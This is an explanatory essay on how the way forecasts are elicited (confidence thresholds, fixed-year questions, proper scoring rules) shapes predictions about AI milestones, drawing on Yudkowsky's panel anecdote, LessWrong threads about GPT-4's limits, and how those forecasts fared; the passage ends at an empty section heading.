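# How asking for confident predictions shapes forecasts of AI, and why people answer in round numbers

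## What it means to ask for a confident prediction

Forecast elicitation means asking people what they expect to happen and recording their answers so that others can compare, combine and later check them. Meteorologists were giving percentage chances of rain by 1920. By the 1970s, decision analysts were interviewing experts to get probabilities for sales, budgets and wars. Researchers now ask specialists, professional forecasters and the public similar questions about AI. Many of these questions concern a *milestone*, a defined AI achievement whose arrival an outsider can check.

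Anyone collecting forecasts of AI must first decide what to ask for. They might ask only for claims that people hold with high confidence, or they might ask for the probability of a fixed event, a year, or a range. The choice affects who answers as well as what they say, because people who feel unsure often stay silent, give a round number or choose an answer near the middle. The cases in the later sections all bear on what each way of asking reveals and hides.

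### Credence, calibration and thresholds

Suppose the milestone is that, by the end of 2030, a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen cooks a set three-course dinner, without human help, in at least nine of ten public trials. The detail is meant to satisfy the "clairvoyance test", which *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) recommends for any question. A question passes if someone who sees the future could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "Robots will be able to cook" fails because the clairvoyant would need to ask which robots, what dish and how often.

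A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability she privately gives it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An interviewer can measure it by asking her to choose between bets. Stael von Holstein and Matheson use a spinning disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The person chooses between winning a prize if the robot passes and winning it if the disk stops with the pointer on orange. The interviewer then enlarges or shrinks the orange sector until she has no preference. If orange then covers 70% of the disk, her credence is 0.7. The disk works best for credences between 0.1 and 0.9, because people have trouble telling very small sectors apart.

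*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. Higher stated chances did go with more rain, but the highest were much too high. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more.

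Skill also requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) therefore want forecasts to be as sharp as calibration allows. A forecast is sharper when it concentrates its probability on fewer outcomes.

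A *confidence threshold* is the minimum credence a person must have before her answer counts, as in "tell us only what you are at least 90% sure of". It resembles the Lockean thesis in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes as the proposal that one should believe a proposition if and only if one's degree of belief in it exceeds a certain threshold. Both sort degrees of belief into those that meet the threshold and those that don't. At a threshold of 90%, a person with a credence of 0.12 in the robot dinner and a person with a credence of 0.89 would both report nothing.

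People probably don't read the number in such a request very exactly. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes a classroom exercise about a taxi ride to Heathrow airport. Some participants first gave a journey time that they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others gave one that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but if the result is typical, asking for claims held at 90% may amount to asking for claims people feel very sure of, and people may differ in what they mean by "very sure".

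### Four ways of asking

A collector interested in household robots could put any of these to a respondent:

- A *threshold claim*: "Name something that you are at least 90% sure household robots will, or will not, do by the end of 2030."
- A *fixed-year question*: "What is the probability that a robot passes the kitchen test by the end of 2030?"
- A *fixed-probability question*: "By what year is there a 50% chance that a robot has passed?"
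- An *interval*: "Give a range of years that has a 90% chance of containing the year in which a robot first passes." This is a *90% interval*.

In principle, fixed-year and fixed-probability questions pick out points on the same curve, which shows a person's credence that the milestone will have arrived by each year. Someone whose curve reaches 50% in 2034 should answer "50%" to a question about 2034 and "2034" to a question about 50%. (Statisticians call the year that goes with a given probability a quantile or fractile, and the one at 50% the median.) But naming a year is harder than giving a probability. Stael von Holstein and Matheson point out that a person giving a probability has one event to weigh, whereas a person giving a value, such as a year, must consider a series of events until one feels right. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* supports this with an experiment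 in which participants gave slightly but consistently more accurate and more orderly answers when the value was fixed and they were asked for the probability. Most participants also preferred that format.

Fixed-year questions have their own problems. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that people neglect time, and may give much the same probability to a war within a month as to a war within a year. Their probabilities are then too high for short periods and too low for long ones. The values mentioned in the questions can also influence the answers. In another exercise in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, about 180 course participants gave probabilities that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 2 million and that it exceeded 8 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. A list of years could well have the same effect.

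A fixed-probability question assumes that the person's credence reaches 50% at some point. Someone who gives the robot a 30% chance of ever passing can't truthfully name a year. The known problem with intervals is *overprecision*, the tendency to give ranges too narrow for the confidence claimed. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. It also notes that some experts narrow their ranges to show that they know their subject, while others widen them for fear of being wrong.

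The threshold claim gives the respondent the most freedom, since she can always reach 90% by choosing an easier claim. A person who gives the three-course dinner a 60% chance by 2030 may be 95% sure of a fried egg by 2035. If she reports only what she considers safe to assert, her answer leaves out what she thinks is likely but not safe, which may well be the interesting part of an AI forecast.

### Withholding, coarsening and shading

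Forecasters use "hedging" to mean quite different things. Brier mentioned it alongside "playing the system", and had in mind a forecaster who writes down something other than what he expects because it improves his score. On the verification pages of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, hedging means giving a probability instead of a definite forecast, so even an honest "70% chance of rain" is a hedge. Because the word covers both candour and evasion, it is better here to name the behaviours separately.

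Take a forecaster, Ana, whose credence in the robot dinner is 0.83.

- *Withholding* is giving no answer because one's credence feels too weak to state. A survey asks for predictions held at 90%, and Ana leaves the box empty.
- *Coarsening* is reporting a wide category or round number in place of a finer belief. Ana says "80%", or "likely", or ticks "over 80%". Broad answer categories of this kind are *coarse buckets*.
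- *Shading* is reporting a probability nearer the middle than one's credence. Ana writes 70%, perhaps so as to look less foolish if the robot burns the soup.

Ana's empty box removes her from the data, although she only followed the instructions. Her "80%" is three points off, and across many people such errors may largely cancel. One can measure how much accuracy rounding loses. Her "70%" is thirteen points off, and if everyone on her side of the scale does the same, averaging over more forecasters will not remove the error.

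An answer of 50% is the hardest to interpret. It could be a credence of exactly 0.5, a rounded 0.53, a shaded 0.65 or a polite way of saying "no idea". Stael von Holstein and Matheson describe another possibility, which is that people naturally start from "fifty-fifty" when an event either happens or does not, and often adjust too little from there. Someone who does this isn't shading her answer, because she faithfully reports a credence that is itself too close to 50%.

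### Ten forecasters and a 90% filter

Ten hypothetical forecasters consider the robot dinner. Their credences that the robot will pass are 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95. The mean is 0.587, so as a group they think the robot is somewhat more likely than not to pass. The collector asks only for predictions held at 90% or above. The forecasters at 0.92 and 0.95 answer "yes", and the other eight don't answer. Nobody answers "no", because even the most sceptical forecaster, at 0.15, has a credence of only 0.85 in "no".

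Only two of the ten forecasters put the robot's chances above 90%, and four put them at 50% or lower. But a reader who sees only those two forecasters' answers, both "yes", will naturally conclude that forecasters agree and are more than 90% confident. The two who answered average 93.5%, about 35 points above the average for the whole group. The threshold for answering caused this entire difference, since nobody lied or shaded their answer.

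The same ten people look more or less united depending on where the collector sets the bar:

| Threshold | "Yes" | "No" | Silent | Share of answers that are "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| At least 80% | 3 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| At least 90% | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% |

The collector can fix most of this problem by also reporting how many people were asked and how many passed the threshold on each side. If ten people were asked, two said yes and none said no, the reader can work out that the other eight credences lie between 0.10 and 0.90. The group's mean must then be at least (2 × 0.90 + 8 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.26 and at most (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.90) / 10 = 0.92. That range is very wide, but it is accurate, and the group no longer appears unanimous.

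The collector cannot recover the mean itself from the counts. If all eight silent forecasters had a credence of 0.15, the collector would receive the same two answers, but the group's mean would be 0.307. The arithmetic also holds only if people were silent because of the threshold. Some may not have read the question, or may have feared a penalty for error (in which case there is a definite credence below which silence is the better choice). In an open call, the collector may also not know how many people considered answering.

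### Scores that make honesty pay

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The obvious formula, which sets a forecaster's score equal to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those numbers, but 0.70 if she reports sun with certainty.

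Under a *proper* scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is the true credence. The best-known example is the Brier score. In its usual form for a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the robot passes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it fails. (Brier's original formula also counts the gap for "no", so that his scores run from 0 to 2.)

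To see why honesty pays, let her credence be p and her report x. Her expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

She controls only x, so she can't reduce the last term, which depends on how uncertain she is. The squared term is zero only when x equals p. If her credence is 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Brier thought that forecasters would learn from a little experience that honest reports score best, and that a forecaster who put down unjustified zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself".

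The *logarithmic score*, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to at least 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who says 0.7 gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the robot passes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it fails. If her credence is 0.7, her expected score is −0.61 for reporting it honestly, −0.69 for shading it to 0.5 and −0.93 for overstating it as 0.95, so this rule is proper too.

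The two rules diverge for forecasts near certainty. Suppose one forecaster gave the robot a 0.99 chance of success, another gave it 0.999, and the robot fails. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who said 1 gets minus infinity. A collector who cares about the difference between very unlikely and extremely unlikely has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

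Proper scoring rules reward honesty only under certain conditions, and real forecasters can break each of them. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) states the result for a risk-neutral expert, who cares only about her average reward. A cautious expert may prefer to say 0.5, because her Brier score is then the same whatever happens. The forecaster must also have no stake in the outcome, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes such stakes as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people for their beliefs. An investor who will be rich if the robot passes may value the reward more if it fails, and so understate the chance that it passes. The standard rules also assume, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains, that the belief is a precise probability, but someone who thinks "anywhere from 40% to 80%" has no single true number to report. Finally, a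 forecast about the end of 2030 can be scored in January 2031, but a probability for 2060 can't be scored for decades, and until then no score can distinguish honest answers from shaded ones.

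## Asking a panel and a forum what AI will not be able to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Most of the panellists agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very far off, but two stayed quiet. AGI has no settled definition, but people usually mean AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. During questions, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were "very confident cannot be done in the next two years".

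After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. (In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", "it" is the jug. If "wide" is replaced with "narrow", "it" is the cupboard.) AI systems had recently scored between 50% and 60% on these, and the panellist who suggested them felt "quite confident" that no technique would bring them to 80% or 90% within two years.

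Scores jumped a few months later. Yudkowsky cites a paper, submitted no more than 44 days after the conference, that reported scores of up to 70%. That was still below 80%, so the forecast stood when he wrote, with a year left to run, and he gave the forecaster credit for leaving a margin. He gives no update on the dishwasher forecast.

Yudkowsky is more interested in the panel's silence than in its answers. He thinks the panellists had been saying what sounded sober and discouraged hype, and that only his question made them consult their own sense of how the field might develop. In his view, most talk of AGI being near or far away comes from "no models" at all. He argues that anyone whose model lets them predict what will be impossible in ten years should also be able to make much weaker predictions about the next two, and should have examples ready. He does credit most of the panel with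 knowing their field well enough to see that they could rule out very little. People in a better position to judge have wrongly ruled things out. By Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

All this rests on a single anecdote from Yudkowsky, who asked the question and had a view to defend. The panelists may have been silent because they lacked models, but people also go quiet when a question is hard or when a wrong answer would embarrass them in front of colleagues. Examining what Yudkowsky asked the panel to do helps to choose between these explanations.

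### Fixing the confidence and varying the feat

Most forecasting questions name an event and ask for its probability. Yudkowsky set the confidence and the deadline and asked the panellists to name the feat. To answer, a respondent starts with a feat she can easily rule out and considers less and less impressive ones until she is no longer sure enough. Her answer is the least impressive feat she can still rule out with the required confidence.

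Suppose that Beth and Carl have these credences that no robot will do a given thing within two years:

| Feat | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Load a dishwasher | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Empty a dishwasher without breaking anything | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Cook a three-course dinner | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Run a restaurant kitchen | 0.99 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 90%, Beth names emptying the dishwasher and Carl names running a restaurant kitchen. Carl names the more impressive feat because he can rule out less. The method is attractive because it reveals that two people who would both call AGI "far off" disagree about how likely AI is to be able to empty a dishwasher. If the threshold rises to 95%, Beth moves up to the dinner, while Carl has nothing left on the list and must think of something harder or give no answer.

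Someone who follows the instruction exactly will name a feat very close to the threshold, so some of the answers should turn out wrong. If 20 people each name a feat that they are exactly 90% sure AI will not achieve in time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI achieves at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. One failure among the 20 would therefore not be a sign of overconfidence.

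The table also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Anyone who is sure that AGI won't arrive in ten years can be at least as sure that it won't arrive in two, so every panellist who believed the long-range claim could safely have answered "AGI". That answer would have been useless, because Yudkowsky wanted the least impressive feat. But Carl can be 99.9% sure about AGI and still have little idea where his credence crosses 90%. If he says nothing, that shows only that he can't find that point quickly, not that he has no grounds for his view about AGI.

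A user of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, agreed with most of the essay but made a related complaint. Someone with a perfectly detailed model of AI progress could calculate the chance that a robot can put away the dishes within two years and answer 3.74%. To name the least impressive thing she was very confident AI could not do in that time, the same person would have to search through a great many tasks, which she would have had no reason to do beforehand. She would also have to guess what the questioner meant by "impressive" and by "very confident". In the user's experience, "very confident" can mean anything from 90% or less to 99% or more. On this view, the panel had stopped to think, as a good question should make people do.

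The replier also pointed out that a panellist had little to gain by answering. If the feat she named went undone, she would get no credit, because many less impressive things would also go undone and her answer would look feeble. If somebody achieved it, she would look foolish. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was also in the room, and Yudkowsky remarks, not very seriously, that the panellists knew Hassabis would have DeepMind do anything they named that was "insufficiently impossible". A forecaster who believed this would have to name something harder than the easiest feat she was confident AI would not achieve.

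A threshold question can also mislead readers about what happens after the deadline. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* instead takes specific tasks and estimates the chance that AI can do each one by different dates. Its author, who works at the research group, gave AI a 10% chance of replicating the interactive web interface of a complex economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. For writing a publication-worthy article from data, the estimates were 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the start of 2029. Asked what AI would not do by the end of 2026, at 90% confidence, the author could have named either task. A reader who saw only that answer for the interface probably wouldn't guess that the author gave AI an even chance of replicating it about a year later.

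### Three rounds of questions about GPT-4

LessWrong users later asked one another versions of Yudkowsky's question, this time about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The first thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, dates from April 2021. Many answers were safe predictions. One person said GPT-4 would not play Go better than AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had trained on millions of games. Others said it would be unable to execute code, solve computationally intractable problems, or direct a robot to make a cup of tea.

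The asker kept pressing for riskier predictions. In reply to the Go claim, the asker requested something held with less than 80% confidence but still worth a $100 bet at 2:1. Staking $2 to win $1 breaks even at two-thirds confidence, so on the natural reading the asker wanted claims held at between 67% and 80%. The discussion immediately turned to much easier tasks, such as proposing a legal move in each of 1,000 random chess games, or beating a "random go bot". Another participant took the latter to mean an ordinary Go program picked at random, and was about 95% confident that GPT-4 would not beat an average one even half the time. The asker had meant a program that plays random moves. Such ambiguity matters most for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where a small difference in difficulty can change the forecast.

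A participant who doubted that GPT-4 would understand physics was more careful. They predicted that GPT-4, given the text of school science textbooks without the end-of-chapter questions, would answer no more than half of those questions correctly. For questions that call for synthesis, they predicted 1% and were willing to bet on less than 10%. Nobody seems to have run that test, but the forecast looks wrong. *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, an essay from the weeks after the release, cites OpenAI's report that the model got the top mark in several Advanced Placement exams, including biology, which American pupils take at the end of high school.

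Any bets from this thread would have been hard to settle. The asker had defined GPT-4 as a model released before the end of 2022 with at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two months after that deadline, so on a strict reading it did not meet the definition.

The second thread, from August 2022, was *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. This time the asker told people to state their assumptions but set no confidence threshold, and the people answering chose very different ones. One was above 99% certain that GPT-4 wouldn't run quickly on a home gaming computer. Another put 55% on GPT-4 being worse than a knowledgeable person at helping someone open a Facebook account. Readers can't compare the limits these two people predicted for GPT-4, because they predicted them at different confidence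 levels.

One commenter in the thread described the trade-off, which is that the more confident a person is that GPT-4 will fail at something, the more surprising a success would be. The commenter's favourite answer was that GPT-4 would get five-digit multiplication wrong, because the task was unimpressive, but the commenter thought the chance of failure was only close to 50%. Most of the other suggestions would have been impressive feats, so it was easier to be confident that GPT-4 would fail at them, but this made them less useful as answers.

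A few days later another user opened a companion thread that reversed the question, asking for the most impressive thing that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of being able to do. The asker told people to make the feat more impressive if its probability was above 5%, and less impressive if it was below. One person publicly worked through this, first putting at least 50% on GPT-4 being accurate enough to teach new skills to people who study on their own. To get down to 5%, they proposed that it would perform as well as a middling professional tutor in most undergraduate topics, spotting a student's misunderstandings and choosing suitable exercises. That then seemed more like 10% or 20%, so they added useful brainstorming on graduate-level research questions.

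Because the asker wanted long shots, people wrote down possibilities that a 90% filter would have removed. One commenter went beyond GPT-4 and expected an AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, within five years. Another, with a background in mathematics, replied that this would be "truly shocking" even within a decade, and guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI. In November 2026, a little over four years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

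### What people said, and what GPT-4 did

The August 2022 thread contains about 26 separate answers, not counting one that somebody posted after trying GPT-4. Ten of them stated confidence as a number, giving 15 confidence levels in total because some people made several forecasts. The verdicts in the table come from later comments in the thread.

| Confidence that GPT-4 would fail | Task | Verdict |
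|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | Run in under about a second on a home gaming computer | None |
| 30 to 1 (97%) | Solve a maze drawn in text characters | None |
| 95% | Help with AI research (five related claims) | None |
| 12 to 1 (92%) | Beat a self-described bad player at chess | None |
| 90% | Match an average beginner at an unfamiliar board game | None |
| 90%, later 80% | Give today's date | Wrong |
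| 85% | Recognise a picture made of text characters | Partly right |
| 4 to 1 (80%) | Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | Right |
| 80% | Match a knowledgeable person at explaining how to fit a car's reversing camera | None |
| Over 75% | Play a game such as Battleship consistently well | None |
| 65% | Reverse short strings of text | Wrong |
| Over 60% | Add up letter values across a page of text | None |
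| Over 60% | Count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond nine | None |
| 55% | Match a knowledgeable person at helping someone open a Facebook account | None |
| Over 50% | Play Battleship without illegal or pointless moves | None |

Nine of the 15 levels are 80% or higher, although nobody had asked for high confidence. Every percentage people wrote down, except "above 99%", is a multiple of five, which has several possible explanations. Five of the 15 levels are only lower bounds. "Over 50%" could mean 51% or 98%, so no scoring rule can grade it properly. In the replies, people also gave 70% twice, 90%, "maybe 95%" and "relatively close to 50%" for their own or others' forecasts.

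The forecaster who was 90% sure that the model would not be able to give today's date called the prediction trivial. When someone objected that a rival company's model could already look things up on the web, the forecaster replied, "Yeah ok 80%." OpenAI then included the date in the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation, and the forecaster conceded. The forecast about reversing strings, at 65%, became more exact as the release approached. In March 2023 its author still expected the model to fail on strings of 100 characters but would not have been surprised if it succeeded on 50. After others reported successes with Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot built on GPT-4, the author called the forecast a miss.

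The limerick forecast held up because of the word "reliably". Its author thought that Bing Chat's sample rhymed and scanned well enough, but after more trials decided that the limericks, though good, did not scan "reliably", and claimed a win. On pictures made of text characters, GPT-4 got very roughly 20% right, which was better than the forecaster had expected but far from good.

If the stated confidences in these four forecasts (90%, 85%, 80% and 65%) were accurate, about three of the four should have come true. One did, and one partly did. Four forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, and these four are not typical of the rest, because people graded the ones they could test by typing a prompt. The grading also favours GPT-4, since one good transcript can disprove a claim that it can't do something, whereas people can always blame a bad transcript on the prompt.

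The claims with no number were no easier to grade. When a commenter asked GPT-4 to multiply 12,345 by 13,579 step by step, it got the answer wrong, as the forecaster had predicted. It got the answer right when another commenter split the calculation into three carefully worded prompts. Someone else had predicted that GPT-4 would miss an odd detail in familiar text, such as a remark in a glowing café review that the place was "entirely full of bees". When asked to continue with more reviews, GPT-4 left the bees out of the first and mentioned them in the next three.

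The participants in this thread were a small, self-selected group of enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many readers considered answering but didn't. The tally can show how people answer such a question when they are free to choose their own confidence level, but not what AI researchers, or even LessWrong users in general, believed about GPT-4.

### Choosing the claim that feels safe

Some people find it easier to make an extreme claim than a middling one. A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good, asked for the year by which respondents thought AGI was as likely as not. One commenter had no method that he trusted more than a random number generator, so he tried one, which gave him 2158 and then 2083. He could not say which was the better median. But he found it "much easier" to say that AGI, on his own fairly demanding definition, was extremely unlikely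 by 2035, with a chance of much less than 0.01%.

These two responses are consistent, because a person can know a good deal about the next nine years and almost nothing about the next hundred. But he almost ruled out AGI by 2035, the median answer in the poll, and that is an extremely strong claim. If AGI came by then, a forecaster who had said 0.01% would get a logarithmic score of −9.2, against −0.7 for one who had said 50%. He argued that scaling up present methods would not be enough, and that the breakthroughs still needed were very unlikely to come so soon. He also argued that nobody yet has the correct theory of intelligence, and pointed to four leading researchers with four different routes to AGI. The lack of a correct theory is a good reason not to name a median, but it is hard to reconcile with odds of more than 10,000 to 1, because someone who doesn't know what is missing can't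 be so sure how long it will take to find.

In another forum discussion, about a set of bets on AI milestones, a commenter who worked with robots went through seven of them. On whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the commenter wrote "No in 2026, no in 2030." The commenter also answered no for both years on five other milestones, including a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, though on that one the commenter was "not sure" and only leaned towards no. Answering only yes or no coarsens the forecasts, and a reader who sees the answers without the reasons can't tell a lean from a conviction. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores on olympiad problems. We can't tell whether the olympiad forecast was bad or just unlucky, because the commenter never said how likely they thought a gold medal was. Someone offered a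 bet at 3:1, which would have revealed something about that probability, but the commenter did not want to bet money.

This list also included the dishwasher task. The robot had to wash the dishes and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time an average person takes. The commenter said no for both 2026 and 2030, but would have said yes for 2030 if there were no time limit and the dishwasher were known in advance. We learn more about the limits the commenter expected from these two conditions than from the two answers.

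### Can anyone put the feats in order?

Working down to the least impressive feat makes sense only if AI systems tend to acquire abilities in roughly the order that people find them impressive. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that they do. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022, he refused to make forecasts about GPT-4 because he thought nobody's could be "more than trivially informed". He cited results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. As models grew, some abilities improved smoothly, some stayed at zero and then appeared suddenly, and some never improved. Whether a model "had" an ability could depend on which task the testers chose, and even on irrelevant details of phrasing. GPT-3 learned to translate well at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic.

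He had been tempted to answer the August 2022 question with Morse code. No GPT model could read it, and doing so would certainly be unimpressive. But he expected some future model to read it and had no reason to think GPT-4 would fail, so he kept the answer to himself. He thought readers would learn nothing from his forecast whether or not it came true, and that if enough people guess, someone will guess right and gain an undeserved reputation for insight.

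The worry about lucky guesses is sound, so people should be judged on many forecasts. The unpredictable order of abilities is a weaker reason not to forecast. If small feats arrive in no particular order, a careful person should be unable to rule out most of them with 90% confidence, and should name something much harder, as Carl did. Someone asked for a plain probability could sincerely say 50% or 60% for Morse code. The evidence about phrasing is a more serious problem because it applies to every format. "GPT-4 can multiply five-digit numbers" was false with one prompt and true with three, so anyone collecting forecasts has to specify the prompts, or at least who may write them.

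nostalgebraist did make one forecast, and he kept it vague on purpose. GPT-4 would not be very useful, and for at least a year businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts. He trusted readers to know what he meant. He also volunteered a test, which was that OpenAI expected dramatic growth in revenue in 2023 and especially 2024, and that either this or his forecast would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically, so by his own test he was wrong. He had withheld the narrow claim for lack of a basis and then published a broad one about demand for a product that OpenAI had not yet released.

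Tsvi BT, another LessWrong writer, objects to the demand for a well-defined task. When people ask him for the least impressive thing that AI won't be able to do by some year, he says something like "make lots of original interesting math concepts", and they protest that this is very impressive. He uses mathematics as his example because mathematicians are supposed to write new ideas down as definitions, so others can see when there are none. He suspects that many easier feats, in the sense that far more people can do them, will also be beyond AI for some decades. His examples include picking up little knacks and finding a way of looking at a situation so that it makes sense, but these are hard to describe as tasks. If a task is stereotyped and not too hard, with clear feedback and plenty of demonstrations, he expects AI to manage it soon. Someone who accepts only checkable feats will therefore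 end up with a list of the things that AI is most likely to learn.

People who discussed this with Tsvi BT disagreed about whether it had already happened. One pointed to an "n-cohesive ring", a definition in algebra that GPT-3 had apparently invented almost three years earlier and that a mathematician had found somewhat interesting. Tsvi BT replied that if nobody had a better example by then, it was probably a fluke. Another thought that the claim relied too heavily on the words "interesting" and "creative", and that AI was already creative in most ordinary senses. Tsvi BT accepted that his claim was hard to test, and elsewhere he softened it slightly, saying that some partial formation of new concepts by AI had become plausible.

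The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against him, though not decisively. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm within a day that the steps were valid. Someone who had heard "AI won't make interesting math concepts" would probably not have expected AI to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

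Even so, the proof doesn't contain what he asked for in a form people can use. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The 17 million lines may or may not contain valuable new concepts. A forecast that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would now be wrong, but his forecast depends on what mathematicians eventually find in the proof and whether they agree that it is interesting.

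Another forum answer faces the same difficulty with less than a month to go. Someone asked for the easiest thing that large language models would not be able to do by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2026. For 2030, the answers included convincing forgeries of Dead Sea Scrolls and consistent, idiomatic Elizabethan English. For 2026, the respondent didn't expect the problem in Hoffman's *LLMs for language learning* to be solved, but expected people to find workarounds "that involve lowered standards".

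Hoffman's problem is to build a language course that adapts to the learner. The app would introduce words in a sensible order, avoid silly sentences, and bring old words back at the right intervals. It would adjust when the user paused, rewound or took a month off, and it could listen to conversations around the user and teach the words that came up. It should also be strictly better than the best existing automated courses. He doubted that anyone could build a high-quality version with the technology of the time unless experts put a lot of effort into shaping and checking the material. In a later comment he said newer models had partly changed his mind, because they could do useful research and even some reasoning about new theories.

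There is no clear verdict for 2026. The nearest evidence is a set of test results from Oxford, *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, in which Knight and Edgell (2026) report that the best model depends on the task and that many teachers and students already use these models to teach or learn a language. This compares models on teaching tasks, so it doesn't show whether an app that meets all of Hoffman's conditions exists. The forecast fails the clairvoyance test, because someone who could see every language app on 31 December would still need to ask what counted as "solved" and by whose standards. A narrower part of the problem would have been easy to check. Hoffman imagines asking a model for twenty sentences that use only words and grammar the learner already knows, plus a few listed new words, and anyone can count the sentences that break this rule.

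### When silence counts as a forecast

Yudkowsky later became impatient with people who state dates. In an exchange on LessWrong, he wrote that a person can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. He said he had been telling people for years to stop trading their "stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". His main example was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used a model to estimate that transformative AI was likely to arrive around 2050. He had told her that neither of them knew the answer, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long.

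Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had already been making forecasts. He had a public bet about 2030, had posted about young children not living to see kindergarten, and had attacked the 2050 forecasts hard while barely criticizing the very short ones. The participant inferred that Yudkowsky expected AI capable of destroying humanity by about 2028 to 2030. The participant also thought it unfair to call people fools for believing in 2050 unless one was very confident that such AI would come before 2037. The participant thought it about as likely as not that it would come after 2037, in which case Cotra's explicit forecast would look better than Yudkowsky's implied one.

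The participant interpreted Yudkowsky's silence much as Yudkowsky had interpreted the panel's. A third person thought Yudkowsky could have avoided the problem by rejecting Cotra's argument without saying which way she was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that if he calls someone's best estimate invalid, there is "a certain justice" in her asking which way it is wrong.

Yudkowsky's explanation for not criticizing the short forecasts shows that such a reading can be badly wrong. The participant had mentioned *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title from the start because he expected it to hurt the authors' credibility when 2027 came, but he had kept quiet because he didn't think objecting would have any effect. One of the authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have chosen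 another title if he had complained. Yudkowsky acknowledged that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

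## Experiments in which people may stay silent or answer vaguely

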